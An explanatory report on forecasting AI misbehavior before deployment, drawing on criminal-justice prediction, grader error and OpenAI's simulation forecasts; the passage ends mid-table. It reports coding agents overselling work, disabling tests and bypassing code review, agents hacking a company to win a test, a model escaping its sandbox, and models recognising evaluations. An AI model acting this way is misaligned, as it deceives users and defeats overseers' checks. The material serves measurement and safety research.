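# Flagging AI systems before they misbehave: base rates, feedback loops and error

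## What it means to flag an AI system before it misbehaves

Anticipatory flagging means marking an AI model or deployment as likely to misbehave before it has done so, in order to act on that prediction. A deployment is one AI model at work in one setting, with its tools, instructions and users. Misbehavior is any output or action that meets a written definition fixed before counting begins. Courts and police have tried for decades to predict who will offend and where, and much of the evidence on whether such prediction works comes from criminal justice. Most work on forecasting the behavior of AI systems dates from 2025 and 2026.

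Suppose a developer has finished a new language model and plans four deployments. One will answer customers' questions for a bank and can move money between accounts. Another will write code with access to a company's servers. A third will tutor schoolchildren, and the fourth will summarize medical records for a hospital. The safety team has enough staff to examine only one or two of these closely before launch. It can delay a deployment, restrict it (for example, by requiring a person to approve each transfer), or let it launch and read more of its logs than usual. None of the four has started, so none has misbehaved, and the team has to base its choices on predictions.

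*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, tests customer-service agents in simulated conversations before they talk to customers. A batch of 100 conversations takes under ten minutes. The tests caught failed tool calls (requests from the model to other software) and a server set up without the component that reads those calls. But the simulation replaces every tool that could change something with a stand-in that returns made-up responses. It therefore doesn't test how the real systems behind the agent behave, a source of much of the danger when an agent moves money.

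Predicting misbehavior differs from detecting it. A monitor that reads an agent's actions as they happen and blocks a suspicious transfer is detecting, and a reviewer can later examine what the agent did or started to do. When a system is flagged before launch, there is no such act to examine. Testing involves both detection and prediction. A tester who catches a model lying in a simulated conversation has detected a lie in the test, and uses it to predict lies in real use. That prediction can be wrong if the test is unlike real use, or if the model recognizes the test and behaves differently, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

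### Four outcomes and five measures

A single case cannot show that a prediction was wrong. If the team gives the banking agent a 10% chance of misbehaving and it behaves well, the estimate may still have been right. Predictions need judging over many cases, so take 1,000 deployments with invented numbers:

| | Misbehaves | Behaves well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 (true positives) | 95 (false positives) | 135 |
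| Not flagged | 10 (false negatives) | 855 (true negatives) | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of all cases, flagged or not, that involve misbehavior. Here it is 50 in 1,000, or 5%. *Sensitivity* is the share of cases with misbehavior that the predictor flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The *false positive rate* is the share of cases without misbehavior that it flags, here 95 of 950, or 10%.

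A team that receives a flag needs to know the *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged cases that do misbehave, which here is 40 of 135, or about 30%. This is easily confused with sensitivity. A manager who hears that the predictor catches 80% of misbehaving deployments may think a flagged deployment has an 80% chance of misbehaving, when the chance is about 30%.

*Calibration* is agreement between predicted and observed rates, so that about 10% of cases scored 10% misbehave. If the predictor had given each flagged deployment a probability of 30% and each of the others 1%, it would be well calibrated, since 30% of the flagged deployments and 1.2% of the rest misbehaved. If it had given the flagged ones 80% instead, it would be very poorly calibrated, even though the flags and the table would be the same.

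The harm from the 95 false positives depends on what the developer does after a flag. Reading extra logs for 95 harmless deployments takes some staff time, but delaying each of them by three months might do more harm than the misbehavior the delay was meant to prevent. The table also applies only if every deployment goes ahead, flagged or not. A developer who acts on flags will hold some deployments back, which makes the top row harder to fill in.

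### Recidivism scores and predictive policing

A recidivism score estimates the chance that a particular offender will reoffend. Courts, prisons and probation services use such scores in decisions about bail, sentences, supervision and release. The best-known American one, COMPAS, was the subject of a long dispute over its error rates for Black and white defendants. The Dutch probation service used a score called OxRec about 44,000 times a year, until the Ministry of Justice and Security told it to adjust the tool or stop using it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an investigation had found that OxRec misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases, or about 11,000 a year, and that it relied on outdated data, breached privacy law and risked discrimination. The figure doesn't show how many people the score rated too high and how many too low, and those two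 errors harm different people.

Predictive policing tries to direct police attention before a crime takes place. The term caught on in the late 2000s, when William Bratton, then chief of the Los Angeles police, began working with federal officials on crime forecasting. According to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, the National Institute of Justice, a federal research agency, funded seven police agencies to develop models in 2009 and backed trials in Chicago and Shreveport, Louisiana, in 2011. Two kinds of method came out of this period. Place-based prediction forecasts where and when crime will occur, and departments use it to decide where to send patrols. Person-based prediction forecasts which individuals will offend or become victims.

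R Street is fairly hopeful about place-based prediction, which it sees as an extension of "hot spots" policing. Hot spots policing sends officers to the few places where crime concentrates, and some of the strongest evidence in criminology supports it. That evidence doesn't show whether an algorithm picks those places better than a map of last year's crimes would. The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch is much more hostile. Its explainer *Algorithmic Policing* cites a 2023 analysis of 23,631 predictions that the company Geolitica (formerly PredPol) made for Plainfield, New Jersey. Fewer than 0.5% matched a reported crime. That would be a very poor positive predictive value, although the count misses unreported crimes.

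Courts and legislators have since put limits on some of these tools. In February 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that police use of Palantir's data-analysis platforms in Hesse and Hamburg was unconstitutional. Hesse then narrowed what its system could do and kept using it, according to AlgorithmWatch.

The European Union went further: Article 5(1)(d) of its AI Act prohibits AI systems that assess a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban has applied since February 2, 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, published by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The law firm Wiggin says the ban probably covers, for example, a police system that predicts offending from only age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status.

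The word "solely" narrows that article's ban. The ban doesn't cover systems that support a human assessment based on verifiable facts about a criminal activity, or place-based forecasts that don't profile individuals. Many systems outside the ban still count as "high-risk" and are subject to other duties, including human oversight. The Future of Privacy Forum therefore reads the article as a narrow limit that leaves most crime forecasting legal.

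### What developers and governments do with AI systems today

For AI, the most direct counterpart to a crime forecast is an estimate, made before release, of how often a new model will misbehave. OpenAI makes these estimates by replaying old conversations with the new model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The company has used the results in deployment decisions, according to its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

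Governments also test models before release. In the United States, this is done by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), its partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024 and continue under updated terms. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

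Developers often give CAISI versions of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testing these versions is a sensible way to learn what the model could do at worst, in a cyberattack for instance, but it gives little evidence of how often the version customers receive will misbehave.

An executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), comes closer to a formal flag. It directs officials to set a threshold of cyber capability above which the director of the National Security Agency designates a model a "covered frontier model". Developers can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement. The White House finalized the details in August but had not published them by September 10, according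 to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A month later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers as an unknown, and nonetheless called the arrangement a de facto licensing system. The designation is based on a model's capabilities, which are only part of the information needed to predict its behavior.

Companies also act on their own test results. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These documents describe how each company plans to manage risk as its models improve. The report also says that several companies released models that year with additional safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. These companies acted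 before any harm, and on a much lower standard of evidence than a finding that the danger was likely.

Parts of anticipatory flagging are in use: forecasts of misbehavior rates, screening of individual deployments, and precautions before release. The full procedure, which is still a proposal, would score every deployment, fix a threshold in advance, attach a response to each flag, and later count how many flags were wrong. OpenAI's forecasts cover kinds of misbehavior across a model's traffic, not individual deployments. NIST's announcement gives the number of evaluations but no figure for how well their findings matched the models' later behavior.

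In *A Criminology of Machines*, Campedelli (2025) proposes a more ambitious approach in which AI agents police other AI agents and step in when behavior crosses a preset risk threshold. Campedelli concedes that the idea is provocative and offers antivirus-style software as a precedent. Campedelli also acknowledges serious obstacles, since anomalous behavior is hard to define in an opaque system and people could abuse the policing agents for surveillance.

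### Where the comparison with people holds, and where it fails

The arithmetic in the table is the same for parolees and chatbots. Both can also appear to behave better during evaluation than they do otherwise. People may behave better while they know someone is watching, and Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real deployment and to exploit loopholes in evaluations.

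The largest difference is that a developer can copy a model, run it on the same conversation a thousand times and count how often it misbehaves, then remove one tool or change one instruction and count again. Criminologists have never had this kind of evidence because they can't put a person through the same evening twice to find out whether an offense was likely or a fluke. They have to base recidivism scores on other people who look similar on paper. Repeated runs give AI forecasters better evidence only if the copied situation resembles the real one, which can be hard to achieve, as Nubank's stand-in tools show.

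A developer can also patch a model, so a flag may lead to a repair, whereas a flagged person would face supervision or detention. But a patched model is in some respects a new one, and its old record may no longer describe it.

The legal objection to predicting crime does not apply to AI systems either. The EU's ban rests on the principle that people should be judged on what they have done, and the Future of Privacy Forum ties it to the presumption of innocence. The ban covers risk assessments of natural persons, not of AI models. False positives still harm the customers who wait for a useful product and the firm that loses the sale.

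One difference makes prediction harder. A single set of weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine a model's behavior, can serve thousands of deployments. If a flaw in the weights causes one of them to misbehave, others with similar tools and instructions will probably misbehave too. Let $N$ be the number of deployments, $p$ the chance that any one of them misbehaves, and $\rho$ the correlation between any two. The expected number of misbehaving deployments is $Np$ whatever the correlation, but the variance is

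$$Np(1-p)\,[1+(N-1)\rho].$$

With the table's 1,000 deployments and 5% base rate, the expected number of failures is 50. If the deployments fail independently, the standard deviation is about 7, and a count above 70 would be very surprising. With a correlation of only 0.1 (an invented figure), the standard deviation rises to about 69, and counts near zero or 150 are both quite possible. Those 1,000 deployments then provide about as much information about the base rate as 10 independent ones, so a long track record may contain very little evidence. Shared weights also have an advantage, since one patch can repair every deployment at once.

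Human offending is correlated too, and criminology has theories about why. Campedelli asks whether two of them would apply to AI agents. Differential association theory, which Edwin Sutherland introduced in 1939, holds that people learn crime from those close to them, when they are exposed to more reasons to break the law than to keep it. Social learning theory, from Ronald Akers and colleagues in 1979, adds reward, punishment and imitation. Campedelli regards both as useful starting points that may need major changes, because machine learning is a statistical process without consciousness, AI agents have no guilt or empathy to restrain them, and they could imitate one another faster and more widely than people do. Campedelli also argues, with a mathematical illustration, that models trained more and more on machine-written text will behave less and less like humans.

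These are hypotheses, and Campedelli does not test them on agents. A 2010 meta-analysis that Campedelli cites gives further reason for caution. It found strong support for a link between crime and the company people keep, but weaker support for imitation and reinforcement, the parts of the theory with the most obvious counterparts in machines. It is therefore much safer to borrow criminal justice's statistical methods for judging a predictor than its explanations of why people offend. A developer has little reason to expect that the risk factors in a recidivism score have useful equivalents for a language model.

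Campedelli is mainly concerned that agents that each behave acceptably can produce harm together. Neither a recidivism score nor a test of one deployment is designed to catch this. In Germany's gasoline market, for example, pricing algorithms learned to keep prices at collusive levels without being instructed to. A test of any one of them alone might have found nothing to flag.

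## Defining misbehavior and counting how often it happens

Germany's gasoline-pricing algorithms misbehaved if misbehavior means keeping prices at collusive levels, but not if it means disobeying an instruction. A forecaster has to settle such cases in advance, because otherwise nobody can check later whether the forecast was right. The forecaster also has to choose whether to count bad responses, conversations or deployments, because the rates calculated from the same logs differ greatly.

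### What the label leaves out

Someone who builds a recidivism score needs to know which people went on to commit another crime. No agency has that information, but agencies do have arrest records, so many scores predict re-arrest instead. Re-arrest records miss every offense that the police never heard of or never solved, and they include some people who did nothing. If the police patrol one neighborhood twice as heavily as another, they will probably arrest more of its residents, even if people in both places offend equally often. A score trained on those arrests will rate the first neighborhood's residents as riskier, and later arrests will seem to confirm it.

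Re-arrest is a *proxy label*, a recorded outcome that stands in for the one that matters. Forecasts of AI misbehavior rely on a proxy label too. Nobody can read a million conversations, so developers use a *grader*, usually another language model, to label each transcript as showing the misbehavior or not. They then forecast the grader's label. In their work on OpenAI's forecasts, Williams and colleagues warn that their graders, though validated, may be imperfect. They run the same graders on simulated conversations before release and on real ones afterward. That makes the two rates comparable, but if a grader misses some kind of lie, it will miss it both times, and the forecast will still look accurate.

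The choice of grader can matter more than the choice of test. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) compared five public benchmarks that all draw on AI companies' usage policies. Each benchmark has a set of prompts and a scorer, meaning a grader model with its own instructions and threshold. The study ran 13 open models on the prompts and had all five scorers label the same responses. For the prompts in one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, its own scorer labeled 97% of responses unsafe, while the other four labeled about 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% unsafe. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer treats almost any answer as unsafe, while the scorer with the strictest definition of unsafe requires specific harmful details. The grader models were fairly old, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes, but someone would still have to decide what counts as unsafe.

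The comparison with arrests is only an analogy, and a developer can't use arrest statistics to estimate how often a grader errs. People who forecast AI misbehavior also have an advantage over those who forecast crime, because they can keep the transcripts and grade them again under another definition, while an offense that nobody noticed leaves no such record.

### An example from 8,600 coding sessions

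A coding agent is a language model that reads files, writes code and runs commands for a developer. A session is one working conversation with it. The research organization Transluce published *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by Selena Zhang and the Docent Team, in August 2026. Docent is Transluce's software for analyzing what agents do. The paper covers 8,600 real sessions. More than half came from *SWE-chat*, a public dataset collected from open-source developers, and the rest came from Transluce's own use of coding agents.

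The study measures two behaviors. *Overselling* means the agent's messages would lead a reasonable user to think the work is more complete, or better tested, than the transcript supports. It doesn't have to be deliberate. *Monitor evasion* means the agent weakens a check on its own work without the user's permission, for instance by switching off the tests that run before it saves a change.

The judge, Claude Opus 5, follows a written rubric for each behavior. For overselling, it lists the agent's claims, compares them with what the tools returned, and discards harmless cases such as clearly labeled estimates. For monitor evasion, it looks for a check that applied to the work, an act that weakened the check, and any informed permission from the user. An instruction such as "Commit this" doesn't count as permission to skip the tests. Under both rubrics, an event still counts if the agent later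 apologizes for it or repairs it.

The judge also marks a case as a "tough call" when the arguments for and against are about equally strong and a second reading could easily go the other way. In one example, an agent listed a new menu link as verified although it couldn't see the page, which was behind a login. But the agent had written the link itself, and the update had gone live. The published rates don't separate tough calls from clear cases.

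A case is "severe" if the behavior was flagrant or had serious consequences. In one of the rubric's examples, a project required an approving review before anyone merged code into its main branch. The agent removed the requirement, merged its own unreviewed code, and then restored the requirement.

While refining the rubrics, the team had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, review every case marked severe. It made the best argument it could that the behavior was absent, then decided whether to overturn the verdict. The team reviewed the disagreements and revised the rubric again. This is a good way to remove false positives, but it doesn't catch severe cases that the judge missed. Under the rubric, the judge must also treat unknown facts as not severe. The severe rates are therefore more likely to be too low than too high. The study gives no error rates for the final judge, so it is hard to say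 how much too low they are.

| Share of sessions | SWE-chat | Transluce's own |
|---|---|---|
| Overselling, all cases | 34.7% | 5.7% |
| Overselling, severe | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Monitor evasion, all cases | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| Monitor evasion, severe | 1.9% | 0.0% |

Counting all cases of overselling instead of only severe ones raises the SWE-chat rate about 19-fold, and a still broader definition raises it further. According to the dataset's website, *SWE-chat* (2026), users respond with corrections, rejections or failure reports in 45.7% of the analyzed exchanges with one agent, Claude Code. But users also push back against honest mistakes, and they don't object to false claims they haven't noticed.

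The rates differ even more between the table's two columns than between definitions. With the same judge and rubrics, monitor evasion was about 20 times as common in SWE-chat as in Transluce's own sessions. A base rate applies to a particular group of users and tasks, so a developer who borrows one from elsewhere could be wrong by a factor of 20.

A single user accounted for 41 of the severe evasion cases in SWE-chat, almost half of the total. Transluce suggests that this user's projects had explicit rules for code review, which gave the agent more rules to break. Many other sessions involved no review, so the agent could not have evaded a monitor in them. Dividing by all sessions gives the rate a company would see across its traffic, but counting only sessions with a check to evade would give a higher rate that better measures the agent's disposition.

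The same problem affects comparisons between models. Claude Opus 4.6 evaded monitors in 16.0% of its SWE-chat sessions, and the earlier Opus 4.5 in 6.0%, but each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions. Opus 4.6 may have encountered more review rules. Transluce warns that these comparisons are unreliable and says that a fair one would require replaying the same tasks with each model. A safety team that used the published rates to decide which model to flag could easily flag the wrong one.

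### Turns, sessions and deployments

At its first release, *SWE-chat* had 6,000 sessions with more than 63,000 user prompts and 355,000 tool calls, or about 10 prompts and 59 tool calls per session. If each session with severe monitor evasion contained exactly one bad act, the 1.9% of sessions would correspond to about 0.18% of prompts and 0.03% of tool calls. All three figures describe the same events, so a company that wants to look safe can report the smallest.

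Williams and colleagues count by the turn: their graders label only the model's last response in each conversation. A developer who decides about deployments has to convert such a rate. If each turn has probability $p$ of being bad and turns are independent, the probability of at least one bad turn in $n$ is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

A model that produces 4.6 bad turns per 100,000 is a little above the 3 per 100,000 that Williams and colleagues set as their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehavior. At that rate, a deployment of 10,000 turns has about a 37% chance of at least one bad turn, and a deployment of 100,000 turns has a 99% chance. The model is the same in both, so the difference comes only from the amount of traffic.

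Turns are often not independent, as the user with 41 severe cases suggests. Suppose that all the bad turns occur in one-tenth of deployments, where the rate is 46 per 100,000. The average across all deployments is still 4.6 per 100,000, but now only about 10% of deployments with 10,000 turns will have a bad one, instead of 37%. A developer who knows only the average rate can't tell whether bad turns are concentrated like this or spread evenly. Flagging is useful only if they are concentrated, because otherwise no deployment is riskier than the rest.

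A large deployment will almost always misbehave at some point, so it is more useful to ask whether it will exceed a stated rate, such as 10 bad turns per 100,000, or do anything above a stated severity. A severity limit suits the banking agent that can move money, since one wrong transfer may be too many, while a rate limit suits the tutor, which will certainly make some poor remarks to schoolchildren over a year.

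Small deployments can break a rate limit by chance. If the limit is 10 bad turns per 100,000, one bad turn in 10,000 is enough to reach it. A deployment of that size with a true rate of 4.6 per 100,000 has a 37% chance of reaching the limit. Over a million turns, the same deployment would have about 46 bad turns, and it would be practically impossible for it to reach the limit of 100 by chance. The definition should therefore be based on the underlying rate and specify how much traffic a developer needs before judging it.

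### What a count of zero shows

Safety teams often find no bad cases in a test. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives an upper limit of about $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If the true rate were above this limit, the test would have found at least one bad case more than 95% of the time.

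A batch of 100 simulated conversations without a failure, the size Nubank uses, is consistent with a failure rate of up to 3%. A team would need about 65,000 turns without a failure to lower that limit to 4.6 per 100,000. Transluce reports a rate of 0.0% for severe monitor evasion in 3,671 of its own sessions, which could be zero cases or one, given rounding. If there were none, the upper limit is about 0.08%, still far below the 1.9% in SWE-chat, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the gap.

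The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, and that the grader catches every event. If the grader catches only half of the events, the limit doubles to $6/n$. Trials that only slightly vary the same few test scenarios are not independent.

Williams and colleagues compare rates by dividing them, so they need an estimate above zero even when they count no bad turns. They use Jeffreys smoothing, which adds half an event to each count and one to each number of trials. For zero bad turns in 100,000, this gives a best estimate of about 0.5 per 100,000, while the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 per 100,000.

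### When false labels outnumber real events

A grader's *specificity* is the share of good turns that it correctly labels as good. With a specificity of 99.9%, a grader will wrongly flag about 100 turns in 100,000. If the true rate of bad turns is 4.6 per 100,000, even a grader that also catches every bad turn will flag about 105 turns, and more than 95% of those flags will be wrong.

Grader errors also make differences between models look smaller. If a new model misbehaves 9.2 times per 100,000 turns, twice the old model's rate of 4.6, the grader will report about 109 cases instead of 105, a rise of 4%. A forecast that predicted no change would therefore look almost perfect when checked against the grader's counts.

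A standard correction comes from medical screening, where Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978. Let $p$ be the true rate and $q$ the rate that the grader reports. Let $Se$ be the grader's sensitivity and $Sp$ its specificity. The reported cases consist of true and false ones:

$$q = Se\,p + (1-Sp)(1-p).$$

Solving for the true rate gives

$$p = \frac{q+Sp-1}{Se+Sp-1}.$$

The correction works well for common behavior, where the judge's specificity hardly affects the result. If we assume, for illustration, that the judge has a sensitivity of 80%, the 34.7% rate of overselling is corrected to 43% with a specificity of 99.9% and to 42% with a specificity of 98%.

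The assumed specificity matters a great deal for severe monitor evasion, which the grader reported at a rate of 1.9%. With the same assumed sensitivity, a specificity of 99.9% gives a corrected rate of 2.3%, and 99% gives 1.1%. At 98% the formula gives an impossible negative rate, because the grader reported fewer cases than its false positives alone should have produced. Either the assumed specificity is too low or chance has reduced the count. The formula also fails when sensitivity and specificity add up to about 100%, because the grader is then no better than chance and the denominator is close to zero.

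At a rate of 4.6 events per 100,000 turns, the correction is nearly useless unless the grader is extraordinarily good. Even if the developer knew that the specificity was exactly 99.9%, the number of reported cases in 100,000 turns would vary by about 10 from sample to sample, more than twice the 4.6 real events. It would take around 2 million turns for the number of real events to be twice the sample-to-sample variation. The developer also doesn't know the specificity exactly. By the rule of three, people would have to check about 65,000 good transcripts and find no false labels to show that false labels are no more common than real events.

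The reported rate limits how common false positives can be. The grader labels only 4.6 turns per 100,000 as bad. All of those labels could be false, but even then its specificity would be about 99.995%.

The correction further assumes that the grader errs as often on real traffic as on the transcripts used to check it. Khan and Hadfield-Menell give reason to doubt this, since their scorers disagreed much more on some sets of prompts than on others. The correction also assumes that every transcript has a true label, but careful people might disagree about Transluce's tough calls, and no formula can determine which of them is right.

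When a behavior is rare, it is better for a developer to have people or a different model recheck every case the grader labels bad, as Transluce did with its skeptic. Rechecking about 105 transcripts takes an afternoon. A second model may make the same mistakes as the first, so some human review is still worthwhile. Cases the grader misses are much harder to find. If it overlooks one bad turn in 100,000, rereading a few thousand at random probably won't uncover it.

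### Where the counts come from

A random sample of real traffic is the best source for a base rate, because every turn has the same chance of selection. But companies can sample only the traffic they are able and allowed to use. Williams and colleagues sampled at random from ChatGPT conversations, but left out business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, programs that call the model directly, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and all conversations with attached files. They say their rates best represent the traffic that remained. That traffic excludes many of the settings where a model can do the most damage.

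Normal use can also look different in samples from different places. Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, studied 4,782 agent sessions by software engineers using JetBrains programming tools. In the third of sessions with three or more user messages, people moved between asking questions, planning, reviewing and running code. Long sessions from three public datasets had markedly different lengths and mixes of tasks. Titov concludes that no single pattern of use is realistic for everyone, which is a good reason to sample from the deployment in question or the closest existing match.

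OpenAI monitors almost all the traffic of its internal coding agents. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), a model reads each finished session, including the agent's reasoning, and sends suspicious cases to people. In five months the monitoring covered tens of millions of trajectories, which are step-by-step records of what an agent did. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which covers behavior such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 reached the moderate level, many because employees were trying to provoke misbehavior.

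Even if all 1,000 were genuine and the total was only 10 million, the rate would be 1 in 10,000, which is 190 times lower than Transluce's rate for severe monitor evasion. The two counts define an event differently, use different units and graders, and cover different users, so this gap doesn't show that OpenAI's agents behave 190 times better.

The zero at the top level is also weaker evidence than it looks. By the rule of three, no events in 10 million trajectories implies a rate of at most 3 in 10 million if the monitor catches everything. If it catches one case in ten, the limit is 3 in a million. OpenAI said in March 2026 that it could not yet confidently measure how many cases the monitor misses. It did find that the monitor had caught every case that employees reported separately, but the cases employees notice are probably easier to catch.

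Installing a monitor that catches more misbehavior will also raise a company's incident count, even if its agents behave exactly as before. In a separate test, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal environments where a model had earlier taken misaligned actions. A new monitoring system caught considerably more of these actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low severity.

By September 2026, far more incidents were known. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models did things that outside evaluators would consider problematic. In the most severe case OpenAI had seen, hundreds of its agents hacked another company, Hugging Face, to do better on a cybersecurity test. The zero from March is consistent with these reports because it covered an earlier period and the ordinary use of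 coding agents inside OpenAI. But it would have been a badly misleading forecast for new models in new settings.

The September total is also hard to turn into a rate. It mixes real use with tests, including some in which the companies were trying to make models misbehave. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, in 1.5% of runs of a test that it could not complete without escaping. According to Mills' sources, companies perform hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. At that volume, small percentages add up to thousands of incidents, which are weak evidence of how often customers will encounter the behavior.

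The research organization METR keeps a list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, of 44 individual cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention, and scores each for overreach and deception. METR took 18 from its own tests, choosing the most interesting from more than 100 cases of cheating. It found 24 in public documents, and companies supplied the other two anonymously. Of the public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. These counts reflect how much each company publishes, so they don't show that Anthropic's models behave worse.

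None of the 44 agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, but this is weak reassurance, because an agent that succeeded would be the least likely to end up on the list. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't catch or didn't report. There is some evidence that companies overlook incidents until they have a reason to look. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face attack, developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed before.

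The list has no denominator, so it can't provide a base rate, but it helps in writing definitions because it shows what agents do when they overreach. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Dongmei Zhang, 2026) used known cases to define types of false report. The study began with SWE-chat sessions in which an agent admitted to a false report, and sorted these reports into eleven types, of which overstated success was the most common. Admitted cases leave out false reports that were never discovered, so the study estimated a rate from a separate sample of 435 reports.

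A new model has no traffic to sample, and developers often have only benchmark results. Benchmarks usually consist of prompts chosen to cause trouble, so their failure rates say little about ordinary use. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, propose to multiply the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by the share of real traffic that consists of such requests. Their example uses an old model, Claude 3 Haiku. It failed to refuse 2.2% of requests about self-harm and 4.9% of requests for hateful content. In a public collection of real chats, these made up 0.05% and 0.14% of queries. The products are about 1 and 7 per 100,000 queries, so a twofold difference on the benchmark becomes a sixfold difference in use. (For violence and sexual content, the paper's results match its inputs only if the two traffic shares are swapped.)

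The method is simple and much better than treating the benchmark rate as a forecast. But it assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as the benchmark's prompts, which test designers may have made unusually blunt or devious. It also counts every answer as a failure, including harmless ones.

For agents, the calculation has to start from kinds of task, because an agent can overstate what it did even when nobody has asked for anything harmful. The expected rate is $\sum_k w_k f_k$, where $w_k$ is the share of real sessions devoted to task $k$ and $f_k$ is the failure rate on that task. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 agents to review collections of files. In two-thirds of runs the agent left some files unopened, and in about four-fifths of those it didn't tell the user, so the failure rate was roughly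 53% of all runs. If such reviews make up 2% of sessions at one company and 20% at another, they would add about 1 percentage point to the first company's rate of misleading reports and 11 to the second's.

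## Forecasting misbehavior before release, and comparing the forecast with a simple rule

A developer who multiplies failure rates by shares of traffic first has to list the kinds of task and find a test for each. OpenAI's deployment simulation doesn't need that list, because it starts from conversations people have already had with the current model. But it takes much more work than assuming the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. Forecasters call that assumption *persistence* (in weather forecasting, predicting that tomorrow will be like today), and a method that can't beat it is hardly worth running.

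### From old conversations to a forecast

Williams and colleagues carry out the simulation in five steps:

1. They pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model and cut off each conversation after the chosen message. The part they keep, called the *prefix*, may contain several earlier exchanges.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply to each prefix, in a setting built to resemble the real product.
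3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
4. The team adds anything new to its list, freezes the grader's instructions for each category, and counts. The share of simulated replies that the grader labels as showing a behavior is the forecast for that behavior.
5. After release, the same graders label real replies, and the team compares the two rates.

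The graders have to stay frozen because a team that could adjust them after release might unintentionally tune them until the two rates agreed. Williams and colleagues also recommend publishing the forecasts and the later checks in system cards, the safety reports that OpenAI releases with its models.

The simulation stops after one reply, so it can't show how a user reacts to the new model or where the conversation goes next. In early experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates.

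The study uses about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which were released between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 20 categories of misbehavior it tracks, eleven concern content, such as hate, help with violent crime, and replies that reinforce a user's delusions. The other nine mostly concern honesty, such as inventing the results of a tool or falsely claiming to have finished a task. The team planned the GPT-5.4 forecasts as a test. It made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 later, when it already had records of how those models behaved.

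### What a correlation of 0.91 is worth

Twenty categories and three forecast releases give 60 pairs of predicted and actual rates. The predicted and actual rates have a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI puts the median error at a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate is 10 per 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks because some of these behaviors are more than 100 times as common as others, and those differences tend to persist from one model to the next. Anyone who knows that fabricated facts are common and extremism is rare will get a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates unchanged.

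Predicting whether a rate will rise or fall is harder. For this task, the study compares the simulation with adversarial prompts, which OpenAI already uses in its system cards. These are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave, and the developer checks whether the new model fails on them more or less often than the old one. The study covered nine kinds of disallowed content over three releases, which gave 27 changes to predict. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right for 12 of the 13, and the adversarial prompts got it right for 7.

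Three of the prompts' six misses were ties. Neither the old nor the new model failed any of the extremism prompts, so the prompts did not show that the real rate had changed by up to 18-fold. The simulation's one miss was sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it predicted a fall but the real rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000. The simulation got 8 of the 14 smaller changes right and the prompts got 9, both little better than chance.

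This is good evidence that random real conversations are a better guide than prompts chosen to cause trouble. But until release, a developer knows only which changes the simulation predicts, not which will turn out to be large. For GPT-5.4, five forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's actual rate by more than a factor of two. Three of those rates moved in the predicted direction, and the other two rose although they were forecast to fall.

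### The forecast that did not beat persistence

The main planned test compared the simulation with persistence on all 20 categories for GPT-5.4. The table shows six of them, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
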